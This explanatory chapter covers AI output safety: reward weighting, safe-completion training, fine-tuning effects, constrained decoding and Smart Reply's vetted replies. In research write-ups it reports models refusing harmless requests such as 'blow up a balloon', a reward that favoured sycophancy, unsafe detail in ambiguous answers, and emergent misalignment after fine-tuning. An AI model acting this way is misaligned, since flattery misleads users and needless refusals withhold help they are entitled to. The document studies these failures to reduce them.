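The starting weights came from a language model's rankings of sample replies. The researchers then changed a few weights by hand, picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, and fine-tuned on those replies. When they increased the weight for fulfilling requests, all three models they tested became more helpful but also more harmful. A developer can therefore use the weights to choose a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

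Because the weights were visible, Gaebler and colleagues could also see that the starting reward favoured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. When they penalised it, the trained models' answers depended much less on the opinions users had expressed. An ordinary reward model could easily have had the same fault without anyone noticing.

### Rewarding a safe partial answer

For many requests, the best response is something between full help and a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), gives the example of a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance. The person asking could be planning a display or an attack. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, gave full specifications when the question was worded neutrally. It refused a slightly more suspicious wording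 that asked for the same information.

Under their alternative, safe completion, the model judges what its answer would enable someone to do instead of guessing what the user intends. For instance, it may give a general overview of how thieves steal cars, but not targeted, practical help. If the user openly states a harmful aim, the model should still refuse.

The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers add OpenAI's safety policy for the subject to each prompt, and a model reasons about the policy and writes an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The researchers then fine-tune on the remaining examples with the original prompts, so that the model learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. An answer can help fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a brief reason and safer alternatives.

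In the second stage, one reward model scores helpfulness, *h*, and another scores safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a useful alternative. Here are invented scores for replies to the firework question, with the sum of each reply's two scores for comparison.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
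|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Safety standards and where to get professional advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| The same, with a few risky details | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.7 |

Multiplying the scores makes the full specifications worthless, whereas adding them would make the specifications score almost as high as a flat refusal. But the last row shows that a slightly unsafe reply can still score higher than a safe one if it is helpful enough, so the method depends on a safety score that drops sharply for any detail that matters.

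#### How well it worked

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model they trained, which differed only in whether the safety training used refusals or safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, four times each.

In the controlled experiment, safe completion improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, a decline the researchers attribute mostly to minor violations. Such violations would be expected if the product is sometimes higher for a slightly unsafe reply. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

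The model trained on safe completions also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scores 1 on this scale and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a point just by adding safety advice to its refusals.

The human ratings are more convincing. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

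| Comparison | Training | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe completions (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

When the newer models failed, the failures were usually less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

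#### Safe completions since GPT-5

OpenAI used the method for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. Its later *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on safe completions for users in general and for those under 18. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later the same month, adds a section on agentic safe completions, for tasks where the model takes actions. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by other researchers, keeps the decision to refuse but adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, so that the refusal includes an explanation and constructive suggestions.

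An outside test suggests that the problem is far from solved. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. They gave these to 20 models and scored every reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, with unsafe replies getting 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with an average of 0.56, and the average for all the models was 0.42. (GPT-5.4 had also generated the prompts, which may have affected its score.)

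On ambiguous requests, general answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). Replies that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe only 19% of the time. This is a problem for safe completion, which permits general guidance as one of its three forms of reply. An overview with no instructions can still reveal the weakest part of a lock or payment system. However, models may have given general answers mainly to the most dangerous requests, so the figures don't prove that changing the form of a reply would make it safer.

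The models were also sensitive to wording, as o3 had been. Uppaal and colleagues worded each ambiguous question in five ways. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of the questions, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the rest had some of each. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model graded the replies. On ambiguous prompts, its harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while people's ratings differed from one another by 0.56.

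GPT-5.4 could identify the risk in some prompts but still included too much detail when it wrote the reply. When the researchers showed it the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response was appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can teach a model to refuse anything that looks like a harmful request. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon because many of its training examples pair "blow up" with a refusal.

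The wording of the training examples makes a large difference. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took four models with no earlier training in following instructions and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Most such responses begin with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim made several versions of the responses, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The table shows how often two of the models then complied with requests from two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones.

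| Model | Safe responses in training | Harmful requests, AdvBench | Harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless requests, XSTest | Harmless requests, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Stock refusal, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Reason that names the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
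| Mistral (7B) | Stock refusal, then reason | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral (7B) | Reason only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral (7B) | Reason that names the request | 6% | 8% | 83% | 85% |

Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced false refusals. A reason that named the requested act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", worked better than one that referred only to "this kind of behavior". Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable across the versions. That is fair for Llama and for both models on four sets of requests written to get around refusals. But Mistral became less safe on MaliciousInstruct, complying with 8% of the requests after the most specific training and none after the usual kind.

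Llama's low compliance with harmless requests seems to come as much from repeating one phrase in training as from refusing. When the researchers replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!", Llama complied with only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests in the two collections. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised compliance to 55% on both. In another test, they added the stock refusal only when a request contained the word "shoot". Compliance with harmless questions containing that word fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% or higher when they tied the refusal to another word, such as "drug" or "steal". The training had connected a fixed opening to a single word, much as early toxicity classifiers connected the word "gay" with abuse.

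Training on specific reasons is probably the best-supported remedy for a developer who writes safety examples, since it needs no extra computation when the model runs. It also combined well with two methods that adjust a model while it writes. For models that reason before answering, another option is Kim and Kumar's method, which rewards the reasoning trace and the answer separately.

### Safety after later fine-tuning

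Companies often fine-tune a model further for their own purposes, which can weaken its safety training even if the new examples are harmless. Suppose the landlord trains a chatbot on 10,000 old repair conversations in which staff always tried to help. Training on these conversations makes helpful answers more likely and does nothing to reinforce refusals of harmful requests.

The reward formula shows why the earlier training offers limited protection. Reducing a reply's reward by 5β lowered its probability from 1% to 0.0068%. If later training with the same drift penalty happens to raise that reply's reward by 5β, its probability returns to 1%. If the first round of training had reduced the probability to zero, no finite reward could have restored it.

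The most practical remedy is to include safety examples in the later training. Kim and Kim show that making them a fifth of the training examples can be enough to keep compliance with harmful requests in the low single digits while a model learns to follow ordinary instructions. Their models had no earlier safety training to lose, so this is indirect evidence, and the landlord should still repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning. Mixing in safety examples also does nothing to stop someone who is trying to restore the harmful ability. Removing dangerous material before pretraining, as in *Deep Ignorance*, has better support as a defense against that.

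Later fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment. If the landlord's old conversations include a lot of dangerous advice about boilers, the new model may start giving harmful answers about medicine or money as well. The remedy with the most direct evidence is to remove the weights behind the problem before fine-tuning, as Orgad and colleagues did, but a company that rents a model from a developer usually can't edit its weights. It can check its examples for bad advice before training, then test the trained model on subjects the examples didn't cover.

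## How a model is made to choose from a candidate set

Fine-tuning makes harmful replies rarer, but later fine-tuning can undo this improvement. Changing the model's weights doesn't change a candidate set, because software outside the model determines which outputs are possible. The model influences only which of them the user gets. There are several ways to build such a system, and they differ in how much computation they use and which candidate they pick.

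Suppose the landlord stops using open generation and writes 200 replies to tenants' messages, such as "Please send a photo of the leak." These replies are the candidate set *R*, and the full prompt, including the tenant's message, is *x*.

### Scoring every candidate

In candidate scoring, the software computes the model's probability for every member of *R* and returns the member with the highest:

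$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} P(r \mid x)$$

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google system that suggested short replies to emails and used this rule as its starting point. The model scores candidate replies instead of writing its own. The software feeds it each candidate and multiplies together the probabilities it assigns to the candidate's tokens. The product should include the probability of the token that ends the reply. Otherwise "No" would never score below "No, sorry", since each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1.

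Take a candidate set with only two replies, "Yes, sure" and "No, sorry", and a tenant who asks, "I can smell gas. Can I relight the boiler?" (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the comma and the end of the reply.)

| Candidate | First word | Second word, given the first | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, sure | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 25% |
| No, sorry | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 75% |

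Candidate scoring returns "No, sorry". The model assigns the other 99.2% of its probability to replies outside the set, such as "Leave the house and call the gas emergency line", but that probability does not affect the choice.

The amount of computation grows with the number of candidates and their length. With 200 replies of ten tokens each, the model has to process 2,000 tokens for every message, which is practical. A million replies of that length would require ten million tokens. Kannan and colleagues expected their set to be very large and to keep growing, and scoring all of it would have delayed email delivery.

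### Searching a prefix tree

A prefix tree stores each beginning that candidates share once and branches where they differ. For example, "An engineer will call today" and "An engineer will call tomorrow" branch only at the last word. The software searches the tree using beam search, which starts at the root, extends beginnings one token at a time, and keeps only the best *b* at each step, where *b* is the beam size.

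The search takes about *b* × *l* steps, where *l* is the length of the longest candidate, so the number of steps no longer depends on how many candidates there are. Kannan and colleagues typically used values between 10 and 30 for both *b* and *l*. With a beam size of 16 and a length of 10, the search would take about 160 steps instead of the ten million above.

However, the search can discard the best candidate early. In the example, a beam size of 1 would keep only "Yes", because 0.02 is more than 0.01, and the search would return "Yes, sure". With a beam size of 2, it would keep both beginnings and find "No, sorry". In Smart Reply, the search found the same top reply as exhaustive scoring 93% of the time with a beam size of 16, and 99% of the time with 128.

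Prefix trees now work at a much larger scale. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube recommender in which a language model names videos by writing short sequences of tokens. Without restrictions, the model can write a sequence that matches no video, or one that matches a video too old to recommend. Filtering afterwards might leave nothing to show, so the software restricts the model to a tree of 20 million recent videos. A simple version of the tree, run on an ordinary processor, doubled the time the model took. Rearranging the tree into a table that the model's chips can read quickly cut the extra time to 0.033 milliseconds per step, or 0.25% of the total.

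### Masking tokens

Constrained decoding lets the model write as usual but removes every token that would lead outside the permitted outputs. Unlike a word blocklist, it permits only what is on the list. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that does this. At each step, it tests whether adding each token in the vocabulary to the text so far could still lead to a permitted output. The results form a mask, which the software uses to set the probability of every failing token to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities and picks a token.

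The developer can describe the permitted outputs with a grammar, a set of rules, instead of listing them. The set can then be infinite, like all valid database queries. Using a grammar makes the checker harder to build because the model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. One token might contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next word. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in such systems.

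Speed depends a lot on the tool. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two popular tools on five small models. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each set of rules and slowed text generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 4.9 seconds on average to prepare each set, with a worst case of 19.5 seconds, and slowed generation by 9 to 13% on four of the five models.

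### Why masking and scoring can disagree

In the boiler example, a mask permits only "Yes" and "No" at the first step, so their probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 become 67% and 33%. After either word, only one token is permitted at the second step, so its probability becomes 100%. The mask therefore gives "Yes, sure" 67% and "No, sorry" 33%, whereas scoring whole replies gave them 25% and 75%. If the software always takes the most probable token, it will tell this tenant to relight the boiler every time.

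The mask only checks whether "Yes" can lead to a permitted reply, not how likely the model is to write one. The model would follow "Yes" with "sure" one time in ten and "No" with "sorry" six times in ten, but masking discards these probabilities.

The distortion can be much larger. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a model that writes five random binary digits, with a rule that permits only 00000 or a 1 followed by any four digits. The 17 permitted strings are equally likely, so each should have a probability of 1/17. A mask gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the other four to be 0.

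The exact correction is to multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a permitted output:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(t) \propto P(t \mid x, \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{output in } R \mid x, \text{text so far}, t)$$

In the boiler example, the products are 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, which give the same 25% and 75% as before. For 200 fixed replies, the software can calculate the second factor by adding up the probabilities of the candidates on each branch, but it has to score every candidate to do so. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is generally impractical for a grammar that permits an unlimited number of outputs.

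One approximation estimates the second factor from repeated attempts, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that this can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a very small model to predict the factor from the state of the checker, using 1,000 freely written outputs for each grammar. They measured the remaining distortion with *D*, the quantity that penalises drift in preference training. The distortion was four to five times lower than with masking alone, and writing took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* trains the language model itself with the mask in place and rewards it for the whole output.

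Masking and scoring give identical results if every candidate is a single token and the software ignores what the model would have written next. This is a good reason to use one-token labels where possible.

### Matching by vector similarity and classifying

Comparing vectors avoids generating text altogether. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, trained one network to turn a message into a list of numbers, **h***ₓ*, and another to turn a reply into a list of the same length, **h***ᵣ*. The score of a reply is the dot product of the two, meaning that the software multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

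$$S(x, r) = \mathbf{h}_x \cdot \mathbf{h}_r$$

Vectors used in practice contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A message about a dripping tap has the vector (3, 1), the reply "A plumber will call you" has (2, 1), and the reply "An electrician will call you" has (−1, 2). The replies score 7 and −1, so the software returns the one about the plumber. Training raises the scores of real message-reply pairs and lowers the scores of random pairs.

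The vector method is fast because the software can compute the vectors for all the replies in advance. At first the researchers ran a network on every combination of message and reply, which took five times as long as the original prefix-tree search. With precomputed vectors the system took 2% as long as that search, and with an approximate method of finding the highest scores it took 1%. Processing the message and reply separately reduced accuracy only slightly. With the same training, the slow network picked the real reply out of 100 in 49% of cases, and the vector method did so in 48%. The vector method also needed less computation, so the researchers could train it against more wrong replies at a time, which raised its accuracy to 52%.

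A classifier is simpler still. It has one output for each label instead of one for each token, and turns its scores *s* into probabilities with

$$P(\text{label } k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the landlord's classifier gives "urgent" a score of 2 and "routine" a score of 0.5, their probabilities are 82% and 18%. Classification takes one run of a model that can be far smaller than a chatbot. Smart Reply ran a classifier like this on every email to decide whether to suggest anything, so it didn't have to run a more compute-intensive model on newsletters and spam. But a classifier needs labelled examples and must be retrained to add a label, whereas the landlord can add a reply to a scored list in a minute.

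| Method | Work for each message | Work in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every candidate | Every token of every candidate | None |
| Prefix tree with beam search | Up to *b* beginnings at each of *l* steps | Build the tree |
| Token mask | Ordinary writing, plus a check at each token | Prepare the rules |
| Vector similarity | Encode the message once, then compare vectors | Train two networks and encode every candidate |
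| Classifier | One run of a model | Collect labelled examples and train |

### What the guarantee covers

None of the five methods can produce text outside *R*. This is obvious for the methods that select from a list. Alpay and Senturk (2026) give a short proof for masking in *Attention Meets Reachability*. The mask allows a token only if the resulting text can still become a permitted output, and it allows the end-of-reply token only if the text is already a permitted output. Any reply that finishes is therefore in *R*.

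The system therefore cannot produce harmful text if every member of *R* is acceptable in every context where the system might return it. The output is mathematically guaranteed to belong to *R* for any model and any message, as long as the software has no bugs. But people have to judge whether every member is acceptable in all those contexts, since no algorithm can make that judgement.

Judging whether a reply is harmless in every context is harder than it looks. "Yes, sure" is a good answer to a tenant who asks whether someone can come on Tuesday, but the same reply may kill a tenant who has written to say they can smell gas. The landlord can read 200 replies in an hour but can't read every message that tenants might send. One solution is to keep only replies that would be harmless after any message, such as "We have received your message", but these are not very useful.

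If the judgement is sound, the guarantee is stronger than any that fine-tuning or an output filter can give. Reward training with a finite penalty always leaves a harmful reply some probability, whereas here a reply outside the set has none. A user who manipulates the prompt, or a company that fine-tunes the model on bad examples, can change which candidate the model chooses but can't add one to the list. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Decode-Time Grammars*, writing that their guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". They applied their method to models with between 0.6 billion and 236 billion weights.

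Zhang and colleagues also point out that a mask doesn't guarantee that the model will finish or that the content will be correct. Developers can use OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature to make replies follow a form they specify, but OpenAI warns in its guide that a reply may not match the form if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit. A refusal is usually polite, but nobody at the landlord's company has approved its text. The product should therefore check that the final output is in *R* and show a fixed message if it isn't.

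The guarantee also covers only the part of the output that the software restricts, so it does not cover any reasoning trace the model writes freely before it chooses.

### Labels, fixed replies, templates and free text

Restrictions vary in how much freedom they leave the model. Zhang and colleagues measure this by counting the tokens that the mask permits at each step, |*M*ₜ|, and adding up the logarithms:

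$$\text{free bits} = \sum_t \log_2 |M_t|$$

A step with only one permitted token adds nothing, so a fixed text has 0 free bits. A step with two permitted tokens adds 1 bit. An unrestricted step with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens adds 15.6. Here are four systems that the landlord might build, from tightest to loosest. (The figures assume that each choice between labels, replies or slot values takes a single token.)

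| Restriction | Example | Possible outputs | Free bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | "urgent" or "routine" | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed replies | 200 approved replies | 200 | 7.6 |
| Templates with slots | 10 sentences, each with one of 7 days and one of 4 times | 280 | 8.1 |
| Format with a free-text field | A label and a note of 20 tokens | about 10⁹⁴ | 313 |

Labels are the easiest outputs to check, because a program usually reads them and their wording can't offend anyone. Any harm comes from what the program does with the label.

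**Fixed replies** go to people, so someone has to check their tone and meaning as well as their effect.

**Templates** let the landlord approve ten sentences and get 280 outputs. Their slots are also a good way to keep a model from inventing things. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small model wrote 90 database queries with no restriction on the column name, and all 90 named a column that didn't exist. When the software filled the slot from the database's own list of columns, this error became impossible. In Maninger and colleagues' tests on requests to web services, a mask reduced illegal addresses, methods and arguments to zero.

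A slot is only as safe as the list of values that can fill it. If the template begins "Dear [name]" and the software takes the name from a text box that anyone can fill in, the greeting can contain an insult that neither the landlord nor the model wrote. The landlord also has to check combinations of entries, since "An engineer will come on Sunday at 8 a.m." may be false even though each part is on its list.

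**Formats with free-text fields** are nearly as loose as open generation. Many companies ask a model to fill in a form in which some fields take a value from a list and others take any text. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the type of an element on a web page must be one of six words, but its label can be any string. The landlord's version might require a priority and a note. A priority of "routine" with the note "This tenant is a liar and a parasite" would follow the form exactly. The guarantee doesn't cover the content of free-text fields, so they need the same filters as any chatbot.

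The number of free bits doesn't measure danger. The answer to the tenant who smells gas has only 1 free bit, but one of the two possible answers could kill her.

### Distortions in the choice

A model's probability for a candidate reflects more than how well the candidate answers the message. Length, wording and position all affect it.

**Length.** Every token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so long candidates tend to lose. A reply of two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each scores 0.09. A reply of five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores only 0.03, although the model found each of its tokens more likely. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

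$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

With averaging, the longer reply now scores higher. But averaging can overcorrect and favor long stock phrases, because many of their tokens are easy to predict once the phrase has begun.

When an answer can be worded in several ways, a model may split its probability among them and rank the correct option below a wrong one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", and the wrong ones include "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is also correct but isn't an option, and leave "Whirlpool bath" with less than "Puddle". GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America,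 but chose "Canada" when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

They corrected for this by dividing each candidate's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:", with no question:

$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{P(r \mid x)}{P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

If the question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its score is 100. If it raises the probability of "Puddle" from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, its score is 10, so "Whirlpool bath" is chosen even though it is still less probable.

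No correction is best everywhere. These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model on four of the tests:

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The two Smart Reply systems needed opposite corrections. The original model favoured vague replies such as "Yes!", so Kannan and colleagues penalised replies that suit many different messages. The vector model favoured long, specific replies that people were less likely to want, so Henderson and colleagues added a bonus for common replies. A developer has to test a correction on the model and candidates it will be used with before relying on it.

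In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when competition between wordings can't change the result. If the probability left over after adding up all the candidates is smaller than the gap between the top two, the winner stays the same even if all the leftover belongs to other wordings of the runner-up. With candidates at 0.55 and 0.35, the leftover is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so other wordings can't change the choice. In the boiler example, the leftover is 0.992 and the gap is 0.004, so they could easily reverse it.

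The simplest way to reduce the probability a model gives to outputs outside the candidate set is to list the candidates in the prompt. With this list and two worked examples, competition from those other outputs could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions. For models that benefited from the list, dividing each candidate's probability by its neutral probability generally reduced accuracy. Listing the candidates made some models without instruction training less accurate. Since nearly all deployed models now have that training, a developer should probably start with a list in the prompt and uncorrected probabilities.

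When the candidates are listed in the prompt, a model may favour one because of its place in the list. Holtzman and colleagues mention recency bias, a preference for answers near the end of the prompt, as one of three biases that an earlier method called contextual calibration tries to remove. That method gives the model prompts with no real content and adjusts the scores until all the labels come out equally likely. A developer can also ask several times with the candidates in different orders and average the results. If "urgent" gets 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60%. Two labels need only two runs, but putting each of 200 replies in every position would take 200 runs, so a developer would have to settle for a few random orders.

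### Effects on answer quality

Forcing a model's output into a permitted form doesn't make the content right. Chavan gave five small models 14 tasks that required output with particular fields, such as extracting the items and prices from a receipt. The table compares the models' output with and without masking by XGrammar.

| Model | Valid form, no mask | Valid form, mask | Content accuracy, no mask | Content accuracy, mask |
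|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were only 14 tasks, so a score of 92.9% means one failure and 78.6% means three. The mask fixed every error of form, and often corrected the content as well. For example, two models had written prices as text instead of numbers, and with the mask they got the prices right. But when one task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model only ever requested the search. The mask didn't correct this because the form allowed a single action. The Llama model with 1 billion weights requested both actions and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The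 true accuracy was therefore somewhat lower than the scores in the table.

Some earlier studies found that masks make models reason worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the cause was usually a difference in the prompts or the requested format, and that a mask does no harm if these stay the same. Their proof is short. Let *Y*\* be the right answer, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask permits at step *t* on the way to it. Rescaling divides by *Z*ₜ at each step, so

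$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no *Z*ₜ can be more than 1. The argument assumes that the right answer is among the permitted ones and that any reasoning before the answer is the same in both cases. A similar argument holds when the software always picks the most probable token. If the model would have written the right answer without a mask, each of its tokens was already the most probable, and removing other tokens doesn't change that.

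The experiments mostly agree with the proof. One task was to join the last letters of four names. A model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". With a mask that permitted only four-letter answers, it answered "oyaa". Across the models, restricting answers to the right number of letters raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points more than enforcing the format alone.

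Letting the model reason freely before the mask applies can improve its answers. On school mathematics problems, an older Llama model with 8 billion weights got 71.8% right when it had to reason inside the form, and 77.8% when it reasoned before filling in the form. On the last-letter task, the figures were 2% and 71%. A developer who wants the better answers therefore has to accept a reasoning trace that the guarantee doesn't cover.

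The candidates should also use the words the prompt asks for. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models whether film reviews were "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that permitted only those two words barely changed accuracy. When the mask forbade them and permitted alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points.

The proof is correct, but it shows less than "does no harm" might suggest, because it only compares masking with open generation and counts every answer outside the set as wrong. In the boiler example, masking raises the probability of "No, sorry" from 0.6% to 33%, as the proof requires, but scoring whole replies would have raised it to 75%. Masking also raises the probability of the dangerous reply, "Yes, sure", from 0.2% to 67%. This increase doesn't affect an accuracy score, because dangerous and unusable answers both score zero.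 It matters greatly to the tenant, though, since without masking the model would probably have written something else, perhaps a warning to leave the house. With masking, the software has to return one of the two replies unless the landlord adds a decline option, which lets the model give no answer or pass the case to a person.

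## Replies written or vetted in advance in deployed systems

Smart Reply, the Google feature that suggests short answers to emails, offered three suggestions for about 11% of messages and none for the rest. Its designers published an unusually detailed account of how they built the set of candidate replies. Most of the other evidence comes from mental health chatbots, whose developers often write every reply in advance because a bad one could do serious harm.

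### How Google built Smart Reply's candidate set

Kannan and colleagues started with a model that could write any reply. Because it had learned from real emails, its most probable reply was sometimes one that Google did not want to suggest. For example, "Your the best!" contains a mistake, "thanks hon!" is too familiar for most colleagues, and "Leave me alone" is rude.

Restricting the model's vocabulary would have dealt with swearing and spelling mistakes, but the researchers rejected this because people can be offensive in too many other ways. For example, "Leave me alone" can be offensive even though none of its words is. They decided instead to have the model choose from a fixed list of whole replies.

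The list began with the few million most frequent sentences in users' emails. To protect users' privacy, software had already replaced names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders, and engineers could see only statistics about sentences that many people had written. Excluding rare sentences must also have kept out most elaborate insults, since few people write the same one. A parser then removed minor words, so that "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as versions of one reply.

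Next, the software grouped the sentences by intent. The researchers named 100 groups, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and put three to five examples in each. The software linked sentences through the words and short phrases they shared, then spread the labels along the links. For a sentence without a label, the best estimate given its neighbours is

$$\hat C = \frac{\mu_1 U + \mu_2 \sum_j w_j \hat C_j}{\mu_1 + \mu_2 \sum_j w_j}$$

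Here $\hat C_j$ is neighbour *j*'s probability of belonging to each group, $w_j$ is the strength of the link, and *U* spreads the probability evenly over all the groups. The two μs set how much weight the neighbours and the even spread get. Suppose there are two groups, "thanks" and "sorry", and a new sentence has three neighbours with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 for "thanks". If the link strengths and both μs are 1, the new sentence's probability for "thanks" is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/4, or about 73%.

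The software then picked 100 sentences that still had no group, treated them as possible new groups, and repeated the process until no new groups appeared. Finally, human raters judged whether the highest-scoring sentences in each group belonged there.

That question tests what a sentence means, not whether it could hurt anyone, so a rude sentence would pass if it fitted a group of rude sentences. Kannan and colleagues describe the result as a set of high-quality replies, but they don't report how often users found a suggestion offensive or inappropriate. Their study is good evidence that a vetted set can work in a very large product, but much weaker evidence of how safe it was.

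A stricter check would have been feasible. In one of their tests, ordering the candidates randomly placed the right reply in the top ten 0.056% of the time, which implies a set of very roughly 20,000 replies. One person could read that many in about 56 hours, at ten seconds each.

### Choosing when to suggest a reply

For every incoming email, the classifier estimated the probability that the recipient would answer from a phone, using the words in the message and facts such as whether the recipient had replied to this sender before. The system suggested replies only if the probability passed a threshold. Given one message that received a reply and one that didn't, the classifier scored the first one higher about 85% of the time.

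Kannan and colleagues wanted this step to exclude newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. But the training examples recorded only whether people had replied, and people do reply to sensitive messages such as news of a death, often briefly, so the model had no direct way to learn which topics were sensitive.

For messages that passed, the prefix-tree search usually found the same top reply as full scoring. When it didn't, it still returned a reply from the approved set.

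The model strongly favoured positive replies. If the leading suggestions included a positive reply but no negative one, the software ran a second search among negative replies only and used the result as the third suggestion. Someone invited to a meeting would therefore see "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow" as well as two ways of accepting. Without the second search, the product might have nudged people into agreeing to things. Variety also made the suggestions more useful, since showing the three highest-scoring replies regardless of variety reduced clicks by about 7.5%.

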